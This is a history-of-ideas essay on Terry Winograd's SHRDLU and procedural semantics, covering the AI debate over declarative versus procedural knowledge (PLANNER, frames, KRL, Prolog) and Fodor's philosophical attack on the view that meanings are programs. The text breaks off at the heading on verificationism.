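# Terry Winograd's procedural semantics and the dispute over declarative and procedural knowledge in AI

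## SHRDLU and the idea that a meaning is a program, 1968 to 1973

Procedural semantics is the view that the meaning of a word or sentence is, or can be modeled as, a procedure that a person or machine could carry out. It came out of research on computers that answer questions in English. Its best-known example is SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) between 1968 and 1970. A user typed English sentences about a simulated table of toy blocks shown on a screen, and the program moved the blocks, answered questions about them and stored the facts the user told it. Researchers call this table the blocks world.

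Two disputes grew out of the work. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) argued about whether a machine should store its knowledge as facts or as programs. Philosophers, above all Jerry Fodor, argued about whether a procedure can explain what a word means. An answer to one question need not settle the other, though the two are easy to confuse. An engineer might find that programs are the best way to store what a robot needs for handling blocks, and still be unable to explain why the symbol BLOCK stands for blocks. Someone convinced that meanings are procedures could still build a machine that keeps its facts in a plain list.

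A theory of meaning has to explain how people understand sentences that nobody has uttered before. The meaning of a sentence must therefore depend in some regular way on its words and their arrangement. The theory also has to explain why some sentences have two meanings, some pairs of sentences share one, and some grammatical sentences make no sense. It must also account for reference, the relation between a symbol and the thing in the world that it stands for. One established approach, truth-conditional semantics, holds that to give a sentence's meaning is to say under what conditions it would be true. This works for "The box contains a cube" but less well for "Pick up the cube," since a command is neither true nor false. A procedural account was appealing partly because it could treat commands, questions and statements in the same way.

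### Facts, programs and PLANNER

Declarative representation stores knowledge as statements of fact for a separate, general reasoning method to use, while procedural representation stores it as programs that specify what to do and when. Winograd's doctoral thesis, *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (1971), illustrates the difference with the rule that a thesis is acceptable if it is long or contains a persuasive argument. A declarative system stores this rule as a formula in the predicate calculus, a standard notation of formal logic. To decide whether Sam's thesis is acceptable, a general theorem prover then tries to derive the answer from that formula and the rest of the stored knowledge. The formula doesn't indicate where to begin, so the prover may spend a long time testing whether arguments unrelated to Sam are persuasive.

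The procedural version has the same logical content but adds control knowledge, which is knowledge about which facts or methods to try, and in what order. The program first checks the table of contents to see if the thesis is long. If that fails, it counts the pages, and only then does it look for arguments in the thesis and test whether they are persuasive.

Winograd wrote such procedures in Micro-Planner, a reduced version of Carl Hewitt's programming language PLANNER. Where an ordinary program calls a subroutine by name, a PLANNER program sets a goal, and the system calls up any stored procedure whose pattern matches it. For example, a procedure about supporting things and another about building houses may both need to establish that an object is sturdy, so each sets the goal "X is sturdy." If a programmer later adds a better test of sturdiness, PLANNER will try it whenever that goal comes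 up, and the programmer doesn't have to find the procedures that need it.

PLANNER also keeps a database of plain assertions, for instance that block B1 is red, so SHRDLU was never purely procedural. The first dispute was about how storing knowledge as assertions or as procedures affects speed and ease of change.

### From Woods to Winograd

William Woods treated questions as programs before Winograd did, in a 1968 paper on procedural semantics for question answering. His system for airline timetables turned an English question into an expression in a formal query language, whose basic terms were small programs in LISP, the language of much AI research at the time. One such program would decide whether a given flight connects Boston with Chicago. By Winograd's account, Woods designed the system as a whole without reference to how these small programs worked on the data. Winograd thought this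 partly avoided the issue. An airline guide is a set of tables, which are easy to look things up in, but with less orderly knowledge the small programs would start to depend on one another and become hard to extend.

Woods also developed LUNAR, from 1967 to 1972, to answer questions about the rock samples that astronauts had brought back from the moon. In *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, Winograd (1974) gave the example of a question about the average concentration of aluminum in high-alkali rocks, which LUNAR answered with 8.45569 percent. The system translated English questions into requests to a large database. The facts about the rocks were entered beforehand in a special format rather than in English.

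Winograd added procedures at every level, and each level could call the others in the middle of a sentence. He wrote the grammar as a set of programs, one for each kind of phrase, and made every dictionary entry a program too. The entry for "cube" did little more than fill in a standard form, but the entry for "one," as in "Pick up a green one," had to search the earlier conversation for the kind of object under discussion. Deduction ran on procedures written in PLANNER.

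These parts interact when SHRDLU interprets "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box," a command that Winograd's 1973 chapter *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* takes from a sample dialog. The grammar alone allows two readings. SHRDLU's parser, the part that works out grammatical structure, first groups "the blue pyramid on the block" as one phrase. Before the parser continues, a semantic program handles the word "the" by searching the database for the object. The scene contains no blue pyramid on a block, so the parser backs up and takes "the blue pyramid" by itself, which leaves "on the block in the box" as the destination.

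### A noun phrase as a list of goals

Winograd's standard example was the phrase "a red cube which supports a pyramid." After the parser reads "a," "red" and "cube," a semantic program builds a description from right to left, starting with the noun. Winograd pointed out that a big flea is smaller than a little elephant, so the program for "big" can run only once the description includes the noun.

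The entry for "cube" adds two conditions, that the object is a block and that its dimensions are equal. "Red" adds a condition on color and a marker that restricts it to physical objects, so that SHRDLU can reject nonsensical combinations early. When the parser reaches "which supports a pyramid," the pyramid gets its own description. If both objects are physical, the entry for "support" then adds the condition that the cube stands in the relation SUPPORT to the pyramid. The result is a list of five PLANNER goals, shown here in the simplified notation of the 1973 chapter.

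| Goal | In English |
|---|---|
| `(IS ?X1 BLOCK)` | some object, call it X1, is a block |
| `(COLOR-OF ?X1 RED)` | X1 is red |
| `(EQUIDIMENSIONAL ?X1)` | X1 has equal dimensions, so it is a cube |
| `(IS ?X2 PYRAMID)` | some object, call it X2, is a pyramid |
| `(SUPPORT ?X1 ?X2)` | X1 supports X2 |

The question marks indicate variables. PLANNER takes the goals in order and compares each with the database. If a variable has no value yet, it can take one from any entry that fits the rest of the pattern. Later goals then test that particular object.

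Suppose the database lists a green block B1 and two red cubes, B2 and B3. Pyramid P1 stands on the table and pyramid P2 stands on B3. The first goal matches B1, so X1 becomes B1. The second goal fails because B1 is green. PLANNER then backtracks, which means that it returns to its last choice, undoes it and tries the next possibility, B2. That block passes the tests for color and shape. The fourth goal sets X2 to P1, but B2 does not support P1. PLANNER returns to its most recent choice, the pyramid, and tries P2. B2 does not support P2 either, and there are no more pyramids, so PLANNER goes back further and sets X1 to B3. P1 fails again, P2 succeeds, and the search ends with B3 as the object.

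PLANNER does this searching and backtracking automatically, so nobody has to write it into the description. A flow chart of the same phrase is a complicated set of loops and tests, and Winograd conceded that people do not like to think of the meaning of a simple phrase that way. His solution was to move the loops into the programming language, so that the program would be as simple as the description.

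The order of the goals doesn't affect which objects fit, but it can greatly affect how much work the program has to do. To find "a man in this room", it is better to check who in the room is a man than to go through all the men in the world and check who is in the room. SHRDLU ordered its goals crudely, by a fixed priority between 0 and 1000 that Winograd gave each kind of condition.

### What the sentence does with the description

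SHRDLU answers "Which red cube supports a pyramid?" by putting the list of goals for finding such a cube inside an instruction to find every object that satisfies them. PLANNER continues after its first success and returns every match, and other programs turn the result into an English answer. For a "how many" question, SHRDLU runs the same search and counts the matches. Even for a yes-or-no question such as "Does the box contain a block?", it finds every block in the box, so it can go beyond the question and answer that there are two, a red one and a green one.

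SHRDLU handles the description differently in a command. When told to pick up a red cube that supports a pyramid, it passes the description to the procedure for picking things up without first choosing an object, because an arbitrary choice might be out of reach. That procedure can add preferences, such as for an object near the hand or one with nothing on top. If no object meets them all, it drops the preferences one by one, but it must keep everything the user specified. Here it would have to drop the preference for a bare top, since the user asked for a cube with a pyramid on it.

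Carrying out the command creates further goals. To grasp one block while holding another, the program must first get rid of the one in the hand. It does this by finding an empty space on the table, moving the hand there and putting the block down. SHRDLU records which goal gave rise to which. Each time the user asks "Why did you do that?", it goes up one step in the record and describes the goal it finds. It answers "Because you asked me to" when it reaches the top.

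Statements can become procedures as well. SHRDLU turns "I like red blocks" into a new procedure, which shows that the user likes something by showing that it is a block and that it is red. In this case, the kind of description SHRDLU uses to find an object when answering a question becomes the body of a rule it can apply later.

### What Winograd claimed

Winograd concluded from this that all use of language can be thought of as activating procedures within the hearer, and any utterance as a program that causes operations there. In this analogy, understanding a sentence is compiling it into a program, and answering or obeying it is executing that program. He immediately added that the hearer is intelligent and may do something quite different from what the speaker intended.

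Winograd also claimed that his approach had a wider scope than the semantic theory Fodor had proposed with Jerrold Katz, which aimed to count a sentence's readings, detect anomalies and identify paraphrases. He regarded these as by-products. A phrase is anomalous if the system cannot interpret it, and two sentences are paraphrases if they produce the same internal representation.

Winograd claimed much less about what meanings ultimately are. He declined to give a philosophical answer to questions about the status of a symbol such as #BLUE. He compared the "concepts" in his program to forces in physics, which nobody observes directly but which are useful in equations that predict events, and he called a concept "a fiction of the scientist." The program was not a detailed psychological theory, though it might be a reasonable simulation at a high level. He also did not think that words break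 down into a fixed stock of basic elements. In his view, definitions are circular, and the meaning of any concept depends on everything the speaker knows.

The five goals show in detail how the meaning of a phrase can come from the meanings of its words. But they establish less than the slogan "a meaning is a program" suggests, because they do not explain what makes RED mean red. Inside the program, that symbol connects only with other symbols and with a simulated scene. Winograd's justification was instead that the program could carry on a dialog much as a human user of language would.

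Winograd told an audience in Tokyo in 1974 that dialog was the most obvious way to judge understanding. If I ask you a question and you give a fitting answer, I can usually tell that you understood the question, even if you do not know the correct answer. If I make a request and you carry it out or try to, you understood the request. If I tell you a fact, I can also test your understanding by whether you later do something that depends on it.

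In the same lecture he described ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's program of the mid-1960s, which imitated a psychiatrist. To "I am very lonely" it replied "How long have you been very lonely?" It found the pattern "I am" and copied the rest, so "I am therefore I think" would get "How long have you been therefore you think?" Any sentence with the word "mother", even one about a prince's mother, brought a request to hear more about the user's family. Winograd concluded that people read their own ideas of understanding into a program's behavior, and that a good reply may come from a special-purpose trick. A fitting answer is evidence of understanding, but one has to look at how the program produced it.

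SHRDLU does far better than ELIZA under that inspection, because its replies depend on the state of the table and on what it has done. The inspection also reveals odd gaps. In the sample dialog the user asks whether a pyramid can support a pyramid, and SHRDLU answers "I don't know," because the scene contains no example. The user then tells it to stack up two pyramids, and it tries, fails and answers "I can't." The limit is in SHRDLU's procedures, which it cannot examine to answer a question.

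Winograd himself stressed the weakness of SHRDLU's model of the speaker. The program assumed that people do not ask for information they have just given, so after "Is there a green block on a table?" it took the question "What color is it?" to be about the table. The word "it" is harder to interpret in "I dropped a bottle of Coke on the table and it broke." It means the table if the speaker has just asked for the tool box, but the bottle if the speaker has just asked for the furniture polish. To tell which, a hearer has to work out why the speaker is saying this, and Winograd said that his program's rules touched "only the tiniest bit" of the knowledge involved.

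## Facts or programs: Winograd's 1975 chapter and the frames compromise

By 1974 Winograd had stopped work on SHRDLU and begun a new system on different principles. In 1975 he set out the dispute among AI researchers in "Frame Representations and the Declarative/Procedural Controversy," a chapter in a collection edited by Daniel Bobrow and Allan Collins. He had discussed the same dispute in his Tokyo lectures, where he described the advantages of facts and of programs and then looked for a way to combine them.

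Winograd judged a format for storing knowledge by several criteria. A program that uses it should run fast, even as its knowledge grows. A person should be able to add one piece of knowledge without working out how it affects all the others, a property called modularity. The notation should also feel natural to the people who write in it. He thought no format could be best by every criterion, so a designer has to trade one against another.

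### The case for facts

Suppose a machine holds two statements in predicate calculus, that Fido is a dog and that every dog has an owner. If someone asks whether anyone owns Fido, a theorem prover can derive "yes" even though nobody has entered an owner's name. It can also use the statement about owners to conclude that an animal with no owner isn't a dog. Whoever entered the statement didn't have to plan for either use. Each fact also holds independently of the rest, so people can add facts one at a time.

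Winograd pointed out that the method extends to practical problems by what is almost a trick. To get a structure built out of blocks, one asks whether some series of actions would produce it. The provers of the time could generally find the proof only by working out the actions, so the proof contained the plan, although a prover might conceivably prove on abstract grounds that such a series exists.

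The trouble was speed. Most provers would eventually find a proof if the facts allowed one, but Winograd called this "a significant 'eventually.'" He estimated that doubling the number of facts squared the running time, so if ten facts took a thousand steps, twenty would take a million and forty a trillion. All the systems of this kind had stayed tiny, usually with fewer than a hundred facts and often fewer than ten.

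### The case for programs

In an ordinary program, the programmer decides in advance which piece of knowledge the machine will use at each point, so the machine spends no time looking for it. Well-structured programs don't become less efficient as they grow, and they can include a lot of specific knowledge.

In his 1975 chapter, Winograd adds an argument about the knowledge itself. "Many things we know are best seen as procedures," he wrote, in a passage quoted in *Stanley on the Procedural/Declarative Distinction*, a blog post about a later reading of the chapter. If we want a robot to stack toy blocks, the natural way to describe the job is to write a program for it. He thought procedures had the same advantages for playing games and proving theorems in geometry, where much of the skill lies in knowing what to try.

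Winograd used the term "second-order knowledge" for knowledge about how to use other knowledge. He accepted that one could in theory state it as facts, but thought this extremely difficult outside the context of a particular reasoning process. In his earlier example of judging a thesis, one such fact is that a table of contents is a quick guide to length. Stating this fact has no effect unless someone builds a reasoning method that takes account of it, whereas a programmer can simply make checking the table of contents the first step.

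Programs are harder to change, however. A programmer who alters one subroutine has to consider the effect on every procedure that uses it. A program also does only what its author planned for. Stating that all dogs are animals is also much easier than writing a program that uses this knowledge effectively.

### One fact about "on," written twice

Winograd gave his Tokyo audience one fact in both forms. If a block is on something that is itself on a third thing, the block is on the third thing too. As a logical formula, this is:

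```
∀x,y,z (On(x,z) ∧ On(z,y)) ⊃ On(x,y)
```

In words, for any x, y and z, if x is on z and z is on y, then x is on y. PLANNER programmers would write the same fact as a "theorem," which in PLANNER is a kind of procedure:

```
(CONSEQUENT (X Y Z) (ON ?X ?Y)
    (GOAL (ON ?X ?Z))
    (GOAL (ON ?Z ?Y)))
```

The top line lists the variables and the pattern of the goals that call up the theorem. The other lines are the theorem's steps. Suppose the database holds (ON A B) and (ON B C), and the goal is (ON A C). No assertion matches the goal directly, so PLANNER runs the theorem with A for X and C for Y. It searches for something that A is on, finds B, and checks that B is on C.

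The programmer gains control over the order of the steps and can also recommend which theorems to try for a particular goal.

The same format covers actions. Another of Winograd's theorems puts X on Y by clearing the top of Y, grasping X, moving it there and letting go. A third runs whenever the database gains an assertion that X is on Y and erases the assertion that Y has a clear top. In ordinary logic, adding a fact never removes a conclusion that already followed, so this erasure has no direct counterpart there.

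But the procedure loses some of the formula's uses. If A is on B but not on C, the formula implies that B isn't on C. The theorem can't yield that conclusion, since PLANNER runs it only to establish that one thing is on another. Kowalski (1988), in *The Early Years of Logic Programming*, recalled Hewitt's own explanation that a single implication, "A if B," can become four different PLANNER procedures:

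| PLANNER's starting point | What it does |
|---|---|
| the goal of showing A | tries to show B |
| the goal of showing that B is false | tries to show that A is false |
| the new fact B | asserts A |
| the new fact that A is false | asserts that B is false |

A logician writes the implication once. A PLANNER programmer has to foresee which of the four the machine will need.

The example also doesn't distinguish between finding out whether something is true and making it true. The theorem for reasoning about stacks and the theorem for moving blocks both match the goal (ON ?X ?Y). As written, a question about whether A is on C could make the robot arm pick up A and put it there. Winograd had simplified the example for the lecture, and a working program would have to distinguish the two kinds of goal.

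### Frames

Marvin Minsky of MIT thought that most theories in AI and psychology explained thought in terms of pieces that were too small. In *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (1974), he proposed larger pieces, called frames, that connected facts and procedures more closely. A frame is a collection of facts and procedures around one concept, with slots for a program to fill in for each instance. A matching process tries to give each slot a value that meets the frame's conditions. If this fails, the program can use the failure to help choose a better frame.

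Winograd was working on a version for language with Bobrow at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center. He showed two of its frames in simplified form:

```
GIVE isa ACT
    ACTOR:        person
    BENEFICIARY:  person
    OBJECT:       physical object

PAY isa GIVE
    OBJECT:       money
    REASON:       debt
```

The "isa" lines put the concepts in a hierarchy, and each concept inherits what is true of those above it. Every act has a time and a place, so every payment does too, and so the PAY frame lists only what distinguishes paying from other kinds of giving.

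The slots are what Winograd called "important elements," or IMPs. There may be hundreds of facts about giving, but usually the important ones are who gave what to whom. The marks on these elements are control knowledge, since they direct the program to the facts most likely to be useful, but the program's designer learns nothing new about giving from them.

A general procedure can decide whether an event was a payment by checking it for each of the important elements in the PAY frame. A programmer can also attach a faster, special-purpose procedure to the frame, which is called procedural attachment, and the system will use that procedure first.

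Winograd's fullest example was finding the day of the week. A frame for "day" would hold facts about the calendar, such as the length of each month. One attached procedure looks the date up in a printed calendar and makes no direct use of those facts. If there is no calendar, another counts from a remembered day. To find the day for April 17, 1974, it might start from March 21, which was a Thursday. March 28 was also a Thursday. Another week gives "March 35," which is April 4 because March has 31 days. April 11 was therefore a Thursday too, and April 17, six days later, was a Wednesday.

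Counting is slower, but it works in more situations. If March had only 29 days, a printed calendar would be useless, but counting from Thursday, March 21, would still correctly put April 17 on a Monday. If no procedure for days works, the system can go up the hierarchy and look for one that applies to a more general concept. At the top it might have something like a theorem prover, which has no special knowledge of any task but can combine whatever facts there are.

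Inheritance also caused problems. Someone who usually works on Thursdays stays home if the Thursday is a holiday, so a frame must be able to cancel a property that it would otherwise inherit. March 21 was both a Thursday and a holiday in Japan. A program should treat it as a holiday when predicting what people will do, but as a Thursday when finding it on a calendar. Winograd had no general rule for choosing between the two.

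### What became of the compromise

Winograd told his audience that frames, still a sketch in 1974, were not yet a working system or even a coherently worked out set of ideas. Minsky apologized in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* for often proposing representations without specifying the processes that would use them, a serious gap in a proposal for joining facts to procedures.

The sketch became KRL. *An overview of KRL, a Knowledge Representation Language* (Bobrow and Winograd, 1976) described a system that could run several processes at once from an agenda, a list of tasks in order of priority. Users supplied the strategies for scheduling tasks and dividing up the machine's resources. They could also supply their own procedures for basic operations such as comparing and retrieving descriptions. KRL therefore let people attach programs to a system of descriptions, but Bobrow and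 Winograd left for later the part of the compromise that would have brought the two notations together, which was integrating the definition of procedures with the notation for descriptions.

A year later, in *Experience with KRL-0*, Bobrow and Winograd (1977) presented the first version as one cycle in the language's development. KRL-0's matcher, which compared descriptions, was sophisticated but slow. KRL did not become a standard. Around 1980, designers of such languages often scrapped a language after one use and built another. Frames had more success outside AI. Bernhard Nebel noted in the survey *Frame-Based Systems* that object-oriented programming languages, which became very popular, adopted the same principles of organization.

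### The logicians' reply

Patrick Hayes, a logician who had worked on theorem proving at Edinburgh, was unimpressed by frames as a form of representation. He argued in 1980 that they were mostly a new notation for parts of first-order logic, the standard form of predicate calculus. The PAY frame shows what he had in mind. Its "isa" line becomes the statement that every payment is an act of giving, and its OBJECT slot becomes the statement that the thing given in a payment is money:

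```
∀x    Pay(x) ⊃ Give(x)
∀x,y  (Pay(x) ∧ Object(x,y)) ⊃ Money(y)
```

Inheritance is then ordinary deduction. A payment is a giving, so if the beneficiary of every giving is a person, the beneficiary of a payment is a person.

This translation is useful in practice because it gives frames a meaning that doesn't depend on the programs using them. *Frame-Based Systems* recounts that the designers of frames had specified what frames meant only through what programs did with them. Without an independent account of meaning, it is hard to tell whether two frames mean the same thing, or whether a program has made a valid inference or added a new assumption.

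The canceled Thursday is harder to translate because, in ordinary logic, "everyone works every Thursday" and "nobody works this Thursday" contradict each other. Logicians later gave such exceptions a precise meaning using nonmonotonic logics, in which an earlier conclusion can be withdrawn given new information. The formulas for PAY also leave out the attached procedures and the advice about where to look first. Hayes had a strong case about frames as a way of stating facts, but Winograd also wanted to use them to control reasoning.

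Robert Kowalski, another logician at Edinburgh, addressed the question of control through his work on theorem provers that used resolution, a general rule of inference for predicate calculus. By the early 1970s most North American AI researchers had dismissed resolution, and Kowalski thought Winograd's thesis was probably the most eloquent and influential attack on it. He agreed that the early provers were intolerably inefficient, but he blamed their particular methods. One early method tried to establish a conclusion's n conditions in every possible order, of which there are n factorial. For SHRDLU's five conditions on "a red cube which supports a pyramid," that is 120 orders, and for ten conditions it is more than 3.6 million. An improved method called SL-resolution avoided this by selecting one condition at a time. Kowalski judged that it would have done much better on most of the problems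 that the early provers had handled badly. Winograd's figure of a hundred facts therefore partly reflected the provers then available, and was not a fixed limit on declarative representation.

Kowalski's larger idea was that a logical statement could itself be a program. "x is on y if x is on z and z is on y" states a fact, but it also gives a method for showing that x is on y, which is to find some z that x is on and then show that z is on y. The PLANNER theorem uses the same method, but here the programmer has written only the fact. Alain Colmerauer and Philippe Roussel designed the programming language Prolog around this idea in Marseille in the summer of 1972.

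Kowalski later expressed the principle as a formula in the title of *Algorithm = logic + control* (1979). The logic is the knowledge an algorithm uses, and the control is how it uses that knowledge. He observed there that people generally took Hewitt's case for PLANNER as an argument against logic, though it could equally support separating logic from control.

In practice the two parts are harder to separate. Suppose that A is on B and B is on C, and someone asks Prolog whether C is on A. The answer should be no, but Prolog never gives it. It finds no matching fact, so it applies the rule and looks for something that C is on. It finds no fact about that either, so it applies the rule again, which starts the same search, and this repeats forever. The programmer can fix this by keeping "on" for direct contact and defining "above" separately: x is above y if x is on y, or if x is on some z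 that is above y. Asked whether C is above A, Prolog looks for something that C is directly on, finds nothing and answers no. Both versions describe the stack correctly, so only someone who knows how Prolog searches would have a reason to prefer the one with "above."

Prolog's control is fixed, so the programmer has to improve the algorithm by improving the logic. Kowalski was content with this. Hayes, who had argued that computation is controlled deduction before Kowalski did, wanted to keep the statement of the problem the same and change only the control.

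I would not go so far as to call the dispute dissolved.

Logic programming removes the need to choose between a notation for facts and a notation for programs, but somebody still has to specify what to try and when. This control knowledge can go into the wording of the facts, as in Prolog, or into a separate component. Putting it in the wording sacrifices some of the modularity that made facts attractive, because one true and harmless-looking statement can send the machine into an endless loop. The dispute therefore moved from how to write down knowledge to where to put the control. Neither Hayes nor Kowalski was addressing Fodor's question about meaning.

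### Kinds of knowledge or ways of storing it

Psychologists and philosophers later disagreed about what Winograd's distinction had been. The background is an older contrast between knowing how to do something and knowing that something is the case. Gilbert Ryle's essay on this contrast is the first entry in Rapaport's reading list for students, *Some References on the Procedural-Declarative Controversy* (2001). Jason Stanley argued in *Know How* (2011) that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. If AI researchers had found a separate, procedural kind of knowledge, that would be evidence against his view.

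Stanley drew on a 1999 paper by the psychologists Zoltan Dienes and Josef Perner, who traced the distinction to AI and described it as a question of "how best to implement knowledge." Their example was that all men are mortal. A machine can store this as a general statement and consult it whenever someone adds a human being to the database, or it can use a special procedure that records each new human being as mortal. Both methods produce the same record. Stanley concluded that Winograd was distinguishing ways of deriving knowledge, and that the distinction has no bearing on whether knowing how has a content that can be true or false.

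*Stanley on the Procedural/Declarative Distinction* offers two objections. The first is that Dienes and Perner did find a difference in the knowledge itself, since declarative knowledge represents explicitly that something is a fact, while procedural knowledge leaves at least part of this implicit. The second is that a procedure can end in an action instead of a record, and an action such as stacking a block is neither true nor false.

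Winograd's words give some support to both readings. His remark that many things are "best seen as procedures" sounds like a claim about kinds of knowledge. But he also wrote of "putting knowledge in a primarily procedural form," as if the same knowledge could take another form, and he allowed that even second-order knowledge could in theory be declarative. In Tokyo he described HACKER, a program by Gerald Sussman that learned to stack blocks. When HACKER's procedure failed because something was in the way, the program used facts it already had about obstacles to write a better one. Winograd saw this as learning by converting facts into a more usable form. *Dimensions of Representation*, Bobrow's chapter in the 1975 collection, likewise treats the trade-offs between procedures and declarations as one design question among several.

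Stanley is probably right, then, that Winograd was asking how to build a machine, not how many kinds of knowledge there are. The answer may still be relevant to knowing how. One can replace the program for stacking blocks with statements about what each action does, but a machine that had all those statements but no method for turning them into a plan could not stack two blocks. Stanley could reply that such a machine has the knowledge and lacks only the means to use it.

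## Fodor's attack on procedural semantics and the replies, 1976 to 1982

The dispute over declarative and procedural knowledge did not settle why any symbol in a machine stands for a block. In the later 1970s several researchers proposed procedural semantics as a general theory of meaning for both people and machines, and Jerry Fodor argued that it couldn't be one.

### Procedures as a theory of human language

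In *Towards a procedural understanding of semantics* (1976), Winograd presented procedural semantics as a way to study language, not as a theory about computer programs. He thought that the processes of producing and understanding sentences shape the structure of language, so an account of meaning has to describe those processes. Programs were useful because, at some level of description, they might work as people do. He applied the approach to word meanings and to reference.

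Two linguists, Elan Dresher and Norbert Hornstein, argued in the journal *Cognition* in 1976 that programs like Winograd's SHRDLU contribute nothing to a scientific theory of language, because a program that handles some English sentences doesn't explain why human languages have the kinds of grammar they do. Winograd replied there in 1977 that they were assuming Noam Chomsky's view of linguistics, in which linguists describe what speakers know about their language and set aside how they use it. He wanted a theory of that use. His reply is a fair answer about the aims of his work, but it doesn't make SHRDLU a theory. Someone would still have to decide whether details such as its fixed priorities for ordering goals are part of a claim about people or were only needed to make the program run.

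In "Procedural Semantics" (1977), the British psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird proposed that people translate a sentence they hear into a program in a mental language and then may or may not run it, just as a computer can compile a program without executing it. On this account, someone who refuses to hand over a wallet has understood "Give me your wallet" as well as someone who obeys.

William Woods had a different reason for wanting procedures. Truth-conditional semantics often models a sentence's meaning as a mapping from every possible state of the world to "true" or "false." In a later talk, published as Lotico's *What's in a Link*, Woods recalled asking how a finite head could hold such an infinite thing, and finding only one answer, an abstract procedure. For example, if each of a hundred blocks may or may not be red, there are 2^100 possible arrangements, more than 10^30. Nobody could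 list all the arrangements that make "Some block is red" true, but a short procedure that checks each block until it finds a red one or runs out gives the right answer for any of them.

However, a short formula also covers them all. Brian Cantwell Smith made this point in *Linguistic and Computational Semantics* (1982) about a similar complaint against the logician Richard Montague, whose theory of meaning used infinite mathematical functions. The head needs to contain only expressions that stand for the functions, not the functions themselves. Woods's argument therefore supports some finite representation of truth conditions, which need not be a procedure.

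In *Procedural Semantics*, a 1979 talk, the Stanford philosopher Patrick Suppes went further than Winograd had. He thought that the usual method of assigning sets to words (to "red," the set of red things) worked well for geometry but badly for ordinary English. Nobody had a satisfactory account of this kind for "to," "in" or "on." He proposed that, at the finest level of detail, the meaning of a word is a procedure or collection of procedures. The meaning of "red" is the procedure a person uses in a given context to apply the word.

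It follows that meanings are private, since no two people are likely to use quite the same procedure. Suppes accepted this and explained communication by what he called result-congruence. Two programs may give the same result for every input in some range, even if one has 500 lines and takes 95 milliseconds and the other has 550 lines and takes 135 milliseconds. A speaker and a hearer need only this kind of match between their procedures. If the speaker sees that the results don't match, paraphrase may restore the match.

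His extended example was a child learning what "Add these numbers" means. The teacher builds up the procedure from commands the child already understands:

| Teacher's command | Procedure in the child |
|---|---|
| "Look at this number" | attend to the top of the column and read in the digit |
| "Remember the number" | copy it to a longer-lasting store, before the next digit replaces it |
| "Now look at this next number" | move attention down one row and read in that digit |
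| "Add the two numbers" | look up the sum in a memorized table and store it |

To add a column of 5, 4 and 7, the child adds 5 and 4 to get 9, then adds 7 to get 16. It is natural to say that the child learns the meaning of the command by learning this procedure. It is less clear that we learn the meaning of "red," or of a statement about last week's dinner, by learning a procedure.

### Fodor's argument

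Fodor's "Tom Swift and His Procedural Grandmother" appeared in *Cognition* in 1978. Its targets included Johnson-Laird's 1977 article, and one of its examples was the question "Did Lucy bring dessert?"

1. On the procedural theory, a computer understands the question by compiling it into machine language, the code that its hardware runs. Compiling is a kind of translation.
2. A translation explains what a sentence means only if something else explains what the translation means. The theory therefore needs an account of the meaning of machine language.
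3. Read literally, machine language is about the machine. The compiled question is an instruction to check whether a certain formula is stored at a certain address. It isn't about Lucy or dessert.
4. A defender could say instead that the procedures reach the world through perception, so that the meaning of a word is a procedure for telling whether something fits it.
5. That is verificationism, the view that the meaning of a statement is the method of finding out whether it is true, and verificationism is false.

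### Compiling as translation

Fodor was right that translation alone does not give the meaning of words. Someone who knows neither Finnish nor Hungarian can look up words in a Finnish–Hungarian dictionary without learning what any of them mean.

The philosopher David Lewis had already made this objection in 1972 against linguists who translated sentences into a notation of semantic "markers," which he called "markerese." His targets included the tradition that Fodor had helped to found with Jerrold Katz. Woods had also granted the point. According to the website CogSci Summaries, his 1975 paper "What's in a Link" held that semantics requires both a semantic representation and a connection to the thing referred to.

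Smith distinguished three relations. The first takes a sentence to an internal expression. The second, which he labeled Ψ (psi, for psychology), takes an internal expression to what the machine does internally when it processes the expression. The third, Φ (phi, for philosophy), relates the expression to what it is about. In Johnson-Laird's analogy, compiling is the first relation and executing is the second. The analogy leaves out Φ, which would relate the symbol LUCY to Lucy.

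Yorick Wilks, a British researcher on machine translation, came close to saying later in the dispute that one could do without Φ. In *The “Fodor”-FODOR fallacy bites back* he defended the view that a symbol gets its meaning from its role in inferences with other symbols, and he pointed to the technological successes of systems built that way. Rapaport has argued that implementing a program, which includes compiling and executing it, is itself a form of semantic interpretation.

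Both proposals face the difficulty that Ψ doesn't determine Φ, which Smith regarded as widely agreed. If we read RED in SHRDLU's database as standing for green, and GREEN as standing for red, every search and match inside the program goes exactly as before. The program's internal workings alone therefore can't make one reading right and the other wrong.

Even the procedural notation needed an outside interpretation. Programmers had used Woods's notation in several systems for querying databases, but Fernandes, Ritchie and Moffat (1995), in *A Formal Reconstruction of Procedural Semantics*, observed that nobody had given its expressions a completely precise definition. The published accounts relied heavily on how the LISP programs behaved.

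### Registers, addresses and Lucy

The point about machine language is weaker. Johnson-Laird answered in "What's Wrong with Grandma's Guide to Procedural Semantics" (1978) that Fodor had invented a straw man. Dennett (1991) agreed in *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science*, complaining that Fodor argued from first principles against idealized versions of what people in AI had claimed and took little interest in the details of their models. Dennett had been arguing with Fodor about meaning since the 1960s and was not neutral, but the charge seems fair here. The same program can compile into different machine code on two makes of computer. To see how SHRDLU interprets "a red cube which supports a pyramid", one would look at its list of goals, which is the same on both.

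Fodor published a three-page rejoinder in 1979. Describing procedures in terms of goals instead of machine code does not completely answer him, because it leaves open what makes the symbols in the goals stand for anything.

Smith identified the mistake in the literal reading. In a program that keeps financial accounts, the data may stand for people and their money, but the terms in the program stand for the data. Similarly, in the Lucy example, Fodor was right that the compiled question is about an entry in memory, but this doesn't show that nothing in the machine is about Lucy, because the entry itself may be.

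For Smith, the entry is about her because people interpret it that way. Likewise, a calculator is a computer, and a car is not, because we take the calculator's parts to stand for numbers. He admitted in a note that this makes computation depend on minds, so a computational psychology could not explain meaning in terms of something simpler. This is a serious problem for Johnson-Laird's project, which was supposed to explain how people understand. If symbols in a computer have meaning only because people interpret them, one can't explain how people interpret anything by saying that they have such symbols in their heads.

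Fodor's own theory had the same gap. He held that thinking is computation over sentences in an inner "language of thought," but this doesn't explain what makes those sentences about Lucy either. Dennett recalls a joke by Fodor's collaborator Zenon Pylyshyn that for Fodor it was "syntax—all the way down," and quotes Fodor's admission in 1985 that nobody had an adequate account. The gap in Fodor's theory doesn't answer his objection to procedural semantics, but it means the objection gave no reason to prefer his theory.

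### The charge of verificationism

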